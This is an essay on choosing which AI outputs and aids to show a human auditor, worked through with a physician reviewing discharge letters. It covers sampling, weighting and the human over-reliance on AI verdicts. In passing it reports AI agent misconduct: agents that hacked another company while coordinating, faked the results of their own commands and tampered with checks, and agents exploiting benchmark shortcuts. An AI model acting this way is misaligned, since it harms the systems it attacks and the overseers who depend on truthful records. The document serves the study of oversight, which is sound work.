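*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) treats selection as a problem of coverage. Its method, LIME, explains a single decision by a classifier. For a text, it deletes words at random, records how the classifier's answer changes, and fits a simple model that gives each word a weight. Because people will read only a limited number of explanations, *B*, the paper also describes a method for choosing which ones to show, called the submodular pick.

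The pick starts from a table *W* with a row for each output and a column for each feature, such as a word. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the size of feature *j*'s weight in the explanation of output *i*. For text, the overall importance of a feature is *I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ), so features that matter in many explanations count for more. The coverage of a chosen set *V* is

*c*(*V*, *W*, *I*) = Σⱼ **1**[*W*ᵢⱼ > 0 for some *i* in *V*] · *I*ⱼ

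where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it adds up the importance of every feature that appears in at least one chosen output. A feature counts once, however often it appears.

Suppose the hospital's screen is a classifier and LIME has explained its decisions on five letters. To keep the numbers simple, an entry is 1 if the phrase affected the decision and 0 if it did not.

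| Letter | "comfortable" | "uneventful" | "settled" | "family aware" | "declined" | Coverage on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.56 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.41 |
| Importance | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √1 = 1 | |

The physician has time for two letters. A greedy selector picks the letter that adds the most coverage at each step. It picks A first, which covers 4.56. B and C would then add nothing, because A already contains all their phrases. D would add 1.41 and E would add 2.41, so the selector picks E, bringing the total to 6.97, which covers every phrase. Ranking the letters by their individual coverage would have selected A and then B or C, leaving the total at 4.56.

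Finding the best possible set is impractical for a large pile, but the greedy choice always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee relies on coverage being submodular, which means that adding a letter to a set never increases coverage by more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the submodular pick with random selection in several experiments. In one, a simulated user had to choose the better of two classifiers that looked equally accurate. The submodular pick beat random selection, especially when the user saw only a few examples. In another, people recruited online who were not machine learning experts compared two classifiers that sorted documents into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One classifier relied on irrelevant clues such as message headers, and scored 94.0% on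 the usual test but only 57.3% on new web pages. The other, a cleaned-up version, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Each person saw six documents, each with a six-word explanation, then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. With 100 people in each condition, those who saw the submodular pick chose correctly much more often than those who saw a random selection.

In a third experiment, people marked words that the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. The retrained classifiers were more accurate when people had seen the submodular pick than when they had seen a random selection. People who saw the submodular pick also removed more words, an average of 200 over three rounds compared with 157.

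The paper's most famous experiment, on huskies and wolves, didn't test selection. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever an image contained snow. They showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning a fixed set of ten decisions. The classifier got eight right and two wrong, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students then saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image the classifier had used.

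| | Before the explanations | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some of the change could come from looking at the images a second time, since no group did so without explanations. The "before" column matters for selection because most of the students didn't mention snow, even though the set contained the two exceptions that reveal the classifier's reliance on it. Ribeiro and colleagues also point to an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the religion documents without noticing what was wrong. So choosing revealing outputs may not be enough if the auditor sees only the outputs.

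Coverage has two limits when nobody can define the fault. First, it can only cover features that are in the table. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no list of image patches could explain because the sepia is everywhere. A letter's misleading tone might be similar. Second, showing her the same feature again adds nothing to coverage. In the example above, every other letter adds zero once she has A and E, but she might need to see four letters that say "comfortable" before the word starts to bother her.

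### Matched pairs

Two outputs that differ in only one respect are useful when the auditor can't name her cues. Suppose the physician accepts a letter that mentions the night the patient nearly died, but rejects the same letter without that sentence. The omission must then be part of what troubles her, even if she wouldn't have thought of it. The laser builders in Collins's study could have learned that their short lead mattered by changing only its length.

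Good pairs can take a long time to make. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests AI auditors on recordings of computer use, had professional annotators design pairs of minimally different tasks and record themselves doing both. A recording that completes one task counts as a failure at the other, so an AI auditor can't succeed by checking whether the work looks generally competent. Annotation and review took 7.15 hours for each recording, or 6,077.5 hours for all 850. Rewriting a sentence in a letter takes much less time, but somebody still has to guess which sentence matters. The guesses can improve if each new pair depends on the physician's last answer. A set of pairs also doesn't show how common the fault is.

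### Long transcripts

Selection matters even more when the output is a transcript, the record of everything an AI agent did during a task. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked errors that an AI auditor had flagged in such transcripts. They needed about 20 minutes for each customer-service task and 30 minutes for each data-analysis task. At that speed, the physician's five hours would cover 10 to 15 transcripts.

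Before choosing outputs, it helps to ask whether a transcript could show the fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) went through a checklist of flaws in tests of AI agents and kept a criterion only if signs of the flaw could appear in a transcript and a person or a program could confirm them there. Some flaws don't meet these conditions. For example, someone may have to look at a database to check whether an agent really changed it.

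*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends that auditors choosing transcripts by hand sample across different lengths and look at runs that hit errors or came close to their step limit. It also recommends looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut, and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Auditors can get through more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some. *AgentLens* (2026) addresses lucky passes, where a coding agent gets the right result by a poor route. It scores each run from 0 to 100 on things like whether the agent went through sensible stages in a sensible order or kept retrying blindly. An auditor could start with the lowest-scoring successful runs.

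Simple clues like these seem to help. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) describes a selector that computes simple signals from each interaction instead of having a model read it. In a controlled study, 82% of the transcripts the selector chose were informative, compared with 74% for a simpler filter and 54% for random selection, according to the summary on OpenTrain, a site that lists AI research. Because more than half of the randomly chosen transcripts were informative, the study is weak evidence about rare faults, such as those that occur in 2% of outputs.

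Other tools have an AI auditor read every transcript and pass the suspicious ones to people. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a tool called Docent to do this on three benchmarks and found that agents often exploited shortcuts. Log analysis also turned up a major bug in the software around one agent, after that agent's evaluation was complete. The researchers read a sample of the flagged transcripts to see how many flags were right. *TraceDance* (2026), which automatically finds examples of a requested behaviour in records of real use, ran a similar check on 100 of its picks. Two annotators both confirmed the behaviour in 84, and only one did in another 11.

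Checks of this kind show how often a flag is right, but to find what the tool missed, people must also read transcripts it did not flag. In *OpenClawBench*, people independently labelled 300 transcripts, some flagged and some not, and judged 25 to be anomalous. The automatic labels had caught all 25 but had also marked 20 normal transcripts as anomalous, so only 56% of the automatic flags were right. The human labels are also open to dispute, since two people who labelled the same 140 transcripts disagreed about 22 of them.

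METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) illustrates how a reasonable screen can miss most of the relevant activity, and how auditors can check for this. The investigators were studying how AI agents at OpenAI had come to hack another company, Hugging Face, while coordinating on a message board. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how complete these were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

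OpenAI then used a simpler rule and supplied about 1,200 transcripts that mentioned the board's location. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a likely author. The random messages worked as a check because they came from a separate record that the original search had not filtered.

Nobody could read all of these transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words). AI auditors therefore searched the full set twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, and rated what they found from 1 to 5. They then read the highest-rated passages, along with random samples from every subcategory, and passed a small number on to the investigators, who also read some passages at random. An early search for deception missed that agents were faking the results of their own commands. Follow-up analysis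 revealed this, and a new search for tampering led to at least 96 successful cases. METR warns that its AI auditors were often unreliable and that it still had to defer to them a good deal.

### Estimating the fault rate from chosen cases

When a selector favours suspicious outputs, the share of faults in the evidence set no longer reflects the share among all outputs. Sometimes the selector fixes that share in advance. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), which studies things that coding agents should have done but didn't, began with 5,684 transcripts, most of which contained nothing relevant to safety. It gave its human reviewers 180 candidates with a suspected fault and 180 without. That split is sensible for a test, but a reviewer who concluded from it that agents fail half the time would greatly overestimate the failure rate.

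The physician can avoid this mistake by weighting. Suppose for now that she makes no errors and has ten hours, enough time to read 100 randomly chosen letters from each pile.

| Pile | Letters | Faulty | Letters she reads | Faults she finds on average | Letters that each one she reads represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the screen | 1,000 | 150 | 100 | 15 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 50 | 100 | 0.56 | 90 |

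On average she finds 15.56 faults in 200 letters, a raw rate of about 7.8%. But each flagged letter she reads represents 10 in the pile, and each unflagged letter represents 90. The weighted estimate is 15 × 10 + 0.56 × 90, or about 200 faulty letters in 10,000, which is the correct 2%. The same method works for any sample if the selector has recorded each output's probability of selection, as *Harness-Bench* does. Each fault is then weighted by one divided by that probability.

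The figure of 0.56 faulty letters is an average. There is a 57% chance that her 100 unflagged letters contain no faults, which would make her estimate about 1.5%, and a 32% chance that they contain one, which would make it 2.4%. The weighted method is right on average, but a single faulty letter from the large pile can move the result by almost a percentage point.

If 5% of the unflagged letters were faulty, she would have less than a 1% chance of finding no faults in a sample of 100, so a clean sample almost rules out a rate that high. But if 3% were faulty, the chance would be about 5%, so she can't confidently rule out rates below that. Three per cent of 9,000 is about 270 faulty letters, which is more than the flagged pile contains, so a clean sample of 100 wouldn't show that the screen catches most of the faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 50 faulty letters that the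 screen missed, she would have to read about 520 unflagged letters, which would take 26 hours.

The auditor should divide her reading according to what she wants to learn. The standard error in this table is the typical distance between her estimate and the true rate of 2%.

| How she chooses 200 letters | Faults she finds on average | Standard error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from the whole pile | 4 | 0.99 |
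| 100 flagged, 100 unflagged | 15.6 | 0.76 |
| 70 flagged, 130 unflagged | 11.2 | 0.73 |
| 200 flagged | 30 | No estimate for the whole pile |

The third row follows a rule from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which gives the smallest standard error for a fixed amount of reading. The rule gives a stratum of *N* outputs with fault rate *p* a share of the reading proportional to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). She doesn't know *p* in advance, but a rough guess is enough, since an equal split is almost as good. She would have to read about 340 random letters to match the equal split's standard error. The equal split also shows her nearly four times as many faults as 200 random letters would, so it seems the best choice here if she wants to understand the fault as well as count it.

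### When the auditor makes mistakes

Now give the physician back her hit rate of 80% and her false-alarm rate of 5%. As before, only about 25% of her flags are right in the whole pile, where prevalence is 2%. In the pile that the screen flagged, prevalence is 15%. If she read all 1,000 of those letters, she would flag 120 of the 150 faulty ones and about 42 of the 850 sound ones, so 74% of her flags would be right. In the unflagged pile only about 8% would be. (This again assumes that her rates don't change with the pile.)

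With these mistakes, the weighted estimate comes out at 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. In her two samples of 100, she flags about 16 letters from the screen's pile and 5.4 from the other. Nearly five of those 5.4 are false alarms, and each one adds 90 to the estimated number of faulty letters.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they have a standard correction:

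true rate = (weighted rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the physician this is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), which gives 2% again. But the correction works only if she knows her false-alarm rate precisely. If she believes it is 5% and it is really 4%, the corrected estimate is 0.7%. If it is really 6%, the estimate is 3.3%. Seeded cases can measure the rate, but she would need many of them, because five false alarms on 100 sound seeded letters are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

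Checking her flags would take less work. She flags only about 22 of the 200 letters, so she or a colleague could recheck those against each patient's chart with no time limit. If the recheck removed all the false alarms and kept all the real faults, the estimate would average 1.6%. That would still be too low, because it would miss the faulty letters she passed, but it would be much closer to the truth than 6.5%.

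## What should the auditor be shown about each output?

Once the selector has chosen a discharge summary, it must also choose what the physician sees beside it. Here is an invented letter:

> Mrs Hale, 71, came to hospital with pneumonia and received antibiotics. She spent four days in intensive care. Her fever settled, and by day twelve she was walking to the bathroom on her own. She was eating well and comfortable when she went home. Please arrange a chest X-ray in six weeks.

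Every sentence in the letter agrees with the chart. But the chart also records that on the second night her blood pressure collapsed and the doctors called her family in because they thought she was dying. The letter gives intensive care no more space than her appetite. A family doctor reading it would think she had an ordinary case of pneumonia, and might not watch for the weakness and confusion that can follow intensive care.

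An aid directs the physician's judgement rather than replacing it as long as she still has to decide for herself whether the letter is acceptable.

| What comes with the letter | Example for Mrs Hale | Does it direct or replace her judgement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The letter alone | Neither |
| Highlighted passages | "Four days in intensive care" in yellow | Directs it, perhaps away from the rest of the letter |
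| Retrieved sources | The nursing notes from the second night | Directs it, since she must work out what they mean for the letter |
| AI critique | "The letter omits the collapse in blood pressure" | Directs it if she weighs the complaint, replaces it if she accepts it unchecked |
| AI explanation | An argument, claim by claim, that the letter is accurate | Replaces much of it, because the reasoning is already done |
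| AI verdict with confidence | "Acceptable, 95%" | Replaces it, unless she has already reached her own |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests critiques as an aid, but warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would leave little point in involving them. Critiques can point out faults that people miss. For example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone, according to a summary in Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Complementarity*.

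### Sources, reasoning and verdicts

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also ran the most detailed comparison of these aids. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024, and three trained fact-checkers had voted on the right answer for each. The raters were online workers not selected for fact-checking skill.

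The study's AI auditor worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims.
2. Search the web for evidence on each claim.
3. Select word-for-word quotes from the results.
4. Explain what the quotes imply about each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

It did this 50 times for every sentence. It used the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that agreed with it as its confidence.

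The AI auditor was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Having people judge those 280 and the AI auditor judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI auditor could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI auditor's work, and one saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

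| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI auditor was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is what the other two figures in its row imply.)

Search results with selected quotes were the only aid that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI auditor was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI auditor was right but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Neither search results without selected quotes (68.7%) nor the opposing arguments (64.9%) made much difference.

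Showing a verdict with its confidence, but no reasons, also made raters significantly worse when the verdict was wrong. Raters deferred to the AI auditor even though the confidence shown for these sentences was never above 62% and the screen warned that the verdict could be wrong. Some raters could double their hourly pay by being at least 80% accurate, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI auditor was wrong.

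In a further round, the majority vote of raters who saw the quotes was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

Practice made a large difference. In a later wave, unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The quotes no longer gave them a significant advantage on the 280, and the full output with its confidence made them less accurate than no help. An expert auditor is probably more like these practised raters than like the beginners. If so, showing her an AI verdict is a bad idea, and even well-chosen sources may add little to what she would look up anyway.

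The follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Jain et al.), covers 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. Others saw the question divided into parts, with the AI's answers already filled in for the parts it was confident about. Neither aid changed the overall accuracy of three-person votes much, which was 62.5% with no help, 61.7% with candidates and 64.5% with pre-filled parts. But on questions the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidates, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with pre-filled parts.

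The researchers had tried to discourage deference by shuffling the candidates and hiding the AI's confidence in them, but this wasn't enough. When the AI's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the responses that chose a candidate were correct in a test about deception, and 16% in a test about values. So an AI's wrong answer can be the most convincing one even when people don't know that the AI prefers it.

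One of the datasets asks whether an AI agent's plan is safe, which is close to a real audit. Raters caught 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidates and 84.9% with pre-filled parts. They also became more accurate on safe plans, so the aids may have made them more willing to call a plan safe without much changing how well they could tell safe plans from unsafe ones. These comparisons are observational, and the AI that helped the raters had no web search, even for factual questions, which may explain some of the harm.

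### Checking an answer the auditor has already seen

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would do better if they had more time and could check the AI's answer against independent sources. The participants knew that the AI was usually right.

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 study in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman's team attributed this to people cross-examining the model. But on the factual questions, people who answered correctly had taken fewer conversational turns (4.5 on average) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6), and those who didn't talk to the model at all did best. Recchia's team suggests that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model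 when they didn't. The evidence isn't conclusive, since harder questions could produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was absent from questions about long stories, where people couldn't rely on their own knowledge because they had no time to read the stories in full.

If this explanation is right, the method works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

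In the first experiment, 192 online workers answered two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. The final answers of those who read the arguments were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that the arguments made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong. This finding is weak support for showing both sides, because it came from an exploratory analysis and the people who read the arguments stated probabilities that were further from the truth overall.

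The main experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers went through the following steps over several weeks:

1. State how likely each answer was.
2. Read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
3. Revise their probabilities.
4. Research the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
5. State their final probabilities.

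Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The questions made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people would have done just as well by accepting every answer without doing any research.

They did move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not deferring completely. But even when GPT-4 was wrong, research made them *more* confident in its answer on average. People seem to have treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One participant wrote, "There [was] no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

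The participants weren't experts, and Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias may be weaker in expert judges. The guidance was also poor. Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's questions about the items it had got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence against poor guidance than against guidance in general.

Mrs Hale's letter could easily have the same effect on an expert. If the physician checks its five sentences against the chart one at a time, she will find support for each. Each match is a reason to trust the letter a little more, though none of them has anything to do with what is wrong with it.

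### Highlighted passages

Highlighting adds no text for the auditor to read, so its value depends on how the selector picks the passages. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of picking them with 30 programmers. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to fix each of three flawed pieces of code from Codex, an early AI coding model. One piece had no highlights, one highlighted the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one highlighted the tokens that other programmers tended to change when they fixed the same code.

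| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens that programmers left alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | – |
| Improbable tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 74% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 35% |

Programmers were significantly faster when shown likely edits than when shown improbable tokens, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Improbable tokens were a poor guide because a token can be improbable for harmless reasons. For instance, a function can have many good names, so any particular name is unlikely.

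There is no clear sign that highlighting likely edits made programmers neglect the rest of the code. They left 87% of the unhighlighted tokens alone. Programmers without highlights left 79% of all tokens alone, but that figure includes the tokens programmers were most likely to edit. Excluding those tokens raises it to about 87%, on a rough calculation from the paper's averages. However, the highlights missed a fault in one task, where changing only the highlighted tokens would produce code that passed all the tests but mishandled an unusual input. Three of the nine programmers shown likely edits made that mistake, about the same share as in the other groups.

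The likely edits were close to a best case, because other people had already fixed the same code. An audit has no such fixes to draw on, so the selector must estimate where the faults are. *SpanUQ* (2026) does this by checking whether a model makes the same claim each time it answers. Independent annotators compared 2,000 passages with outside sources. Of the 291 passages with high uncertainty, 77.7% were wrong, so they would be well worth highlighting. But 8.6% of the other 1,709 were also wrong. In these passages, the model had repeated the same mistake every time, so an auditor who read only the highlights would have missed about 147 wrong passages, or 39% of the total.

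Asking a model to mark the false passages may work better. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector of this kind marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as hallucinations. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the misses to mistakes in the human labels. If that is right, the detector missed only about one in ten real hallucinations. Most of these were overgeneralisations or unsupported details.

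Another approach is to highlight evidence that could change the verdict. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, trained a model to do this for decisions under explicit rules. If a benefit requires both residency and employment, for example, a mistake about residency can't change the decision for someone who is out of work. The model was 68.28% accurate at classifying whether a piece of evidence could change the decision, which was better than six alternatives but too unreliable for choosing what to hide from an auditor. The method also requires an explicit rule, which the physician doesn't have.

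A perfect detector of false passages would highlight nothing in Mrs Hale's letter, and the physician might take that as a sign that the letter is sound.

### Explanations of how a system decides

An explanation can also describe how the audited system reached its output. In the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, such explanations seemed to help students notice that a classifier relied on snow. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment with much less encouraging results.

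The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a small tag or a blurred background. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw only its predictions. Others saw one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how much the classifier depended on named concepts, or the training photographs that had most influenced a decision. The researchers told one group about the possible cues and left the other to find them.

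None of the explanations helped people who didn't know what to look for. Among people who did, only the concept scores helped, and only when the cue was visible. Separate tests showed that heatmaps could also wrongly suggest that a classifier relied on a cue. Perhaps the students did better because snow is easy to see and name, and their ten pictures included the two revealing mistakes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all, but a person can still overlook a clue in an explanation.

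This is discouraging for faults that nobody can define, because the explanations worked best for people who already suspected the right fault. An expert's sense that something is off might supply that suspicion, but the experiment didn't test this.

Real examples may be more useful than an abstract picture of what a system has learned. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activated an internal feature of an image classifier, then asked them which of two new photographs would also activate it. Participants were right 92% of the time after seeing real photographs, compared with 82% after seeing synthetic images generated to activate the feature as strongly as possible. They also answered about four seconds faster with the real photographs. Experts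 did no better than lay people.

People also tended to do better when they saw more examples, and when they saw both images the feature responded to and images it did not. Image features are very different from discharge summaries, but the result is a reason to show the physician several real letters, some faulty and some sound, instead of an AI auditor's description of a typical faulty one.

### Faults that narrow evidence hides

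The argument for showing less is that the physician can get through more letters. Suppose she has five hours for the letters that the screen flagged, of which 15% are faulty. Reading only the highlighted passages takes her one minute per letter, the whole letter takes three, and the letter with its full chart takes fifteen. (These times and the hit rates below are invented.)

| What she reads | Letters in five hours | Faulty letters among them | Hit rate | Faulty letters she flags |
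| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlights, when the fault is in them | 300 | 45 | 80% | 36 |
| Highlights, when the fault is in the emphasis | 300 | 45 | 5% | about 2 |
| The whole letter | 100 | 15 | 80% | 12 |
| The letter and its full chart | 20 | 3 | 95% | about 3 |

The 5% is her false-alarm rate. If the highlights carry no trace of the fault, she can't tell a faulty letter from a sound one, so she flags 5% of each. Reading highlights is better than reading whole letters if her hit rate on highlights is above 27%, which seems likely for a wrong drug dose and very unlikely for a letter like Mrs Hale's.

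She can't tell from the highlights alone which of the first two rows applies. If she flags very few letters, the pile may be sound, or the faults may be outside the highlights. She could find out by reading some of the same letters in full, or by being tested on seeded cases in which every sentence is true but the emphasis is wrong.

The full chart includes the night Mrs Hale nearly died, but reading it would take fifteen minutes a letter, so the physician would see only three faulty letters in five hours. A one-page timeline of each patient's stay might be a good compromise. Unlike a source for each sentence, it would show events the letter omits, and the selector could produce it without knowing what the fault is.

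When the auditor sees an aid also matters. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. But the participants in both of Recchia's experiments also committed to an answer first, and they still drifted towards the AI's wrong answers. Those in the first experiment, however, began with an accuracy of only 55%, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to stick with their own answers. The physician has a stronger basis for her judgment. If she reads the whole letter and records a verdict before seeing any aid, her first reaction stays on record even if she later changes her mind. Seeded cases can then show whether the aid tends to correct or mislead her.

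## How does the selection of evidence change the auditor's conclusion?

A selector that shows the physician only genuine, relevant letters can still lead her to a false conclusion, even if no one intends it. Its choices can affect what she infers from the letters she sees, how many of the faulty ones she catches, and what she counts as a fault. These effects need different remedies, some of which interfere with each other.

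### What one faulty letter is worth

Suppose the physician knows the fault rate is either 1% or 10% and thinks the two equally likely. A selector then hands her one faulty letter. How much should that change her mind?

How much a faulty letter should change the auditor's conclusion depends on how the selector found it. If the selector picked the letter at random, a fault is 10 times as likely at a fault rate of 10% as at a rate of 1%, so the letter favours the higher rate by a factor of 10. But if the selector searched 50 letters for any fault and gave her one that it found, the same letter favours the higher rate by a factor of only about 2.5. This is because the search would find a fault with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, at the higher rate, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, at the lower rate. A search of 500 letters would almost certainly find a fault at either rate, so the resulting letter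 would barely help her distinguish between them.

The letter can even favour the lower rate. If the selector checked all 50 and this was the only fault, the relevant probability is that of exactly one fault in 50, which is 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ at the higher rate and 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ at the lower rate.

| How the letter reached her | Probability if the rate is 10% | Probability if the rate is 1% | What it favours | How likely she should now think 10% is |
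| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw | 10% | 1% | 10%, by a factor of 10 | 91% |
| Search of 50 for any fault | 99.5% | 39.5% | 10%, by about 2.5 | 72% |
| Only fault in 50 | 2.9% | 30.6% | 1%, by about 11 | 9% |

These figures hold only if the selector recognises every fault, which no real selector does. Still, the physician needs to know how many letters the selector searched and how many faults it found.

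### Neglecting what the selector left out

Giving the auditor those two numbers may not be enough. Even when people know exactly how evidence was selected, they treat it as if it were a random sample, which is called selection neglect.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then revealed the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting, so anyone who guessed "above" could work out that the hidden numbers were below 100, and therefore 70 on average.

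In one round the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The average of these four is 130. Two numbers stayed hidden, and counting each as 70 lowers the estimate to 110, which happened to be right. The median estimate was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number.

Enke scored each estimate from 0, for allowing correctly for the hidden numbers, to 1, for averaging only the visible ones. People who saw the selected numbers scored about half a point higher on average than the control group, but few of them consistently made half the correction. Among the participants whose answers followed a stable rule, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers. Feedback on six earlier rounds made no difference.

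The main problem seems to be that participants don't think of the hidden numbers. When Enke asked them directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. Participants also neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, even though allowing for the hidden ones was no harder. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see reduced the mean score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

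Averaging numbers is very different from reading letters, but the bias isn't limited to averaging. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in a game where people learned from the results of others' investments.

An older experiment used written arguments, which are closer to what an auditor reads. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students the background to six legal disputes and, for four of them, one side's arguments. The students had to predict how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, would favour the plaintiff. Each case came with a reminder that the jurors had more information than the students. The arguments added no facts to the background, so it wasn't hard to guess roughly what the other side would argue.

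Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes on average, those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. Students who read only one side were also slightly more confident. The ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer were about 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for those who read both. Yet they were no more accurate, and those who read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. The bias was greatest when both sides had strong arguments. In a later version with actors arguing on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to nearly five votes.

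A selector that passes on only suspicious letters gives the physician one-sided evidence, like showing a student only the plaintiff's arguments. Brenner and colleagues found a simple way to reduce the resulting bias. Before predicting the votes, half the students in their last experiment rated whether the arguments they had *not* seen would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had. This cut the gap between the two sides' predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to come from not thinking carefully about the other side rather than from a low opinion of it.

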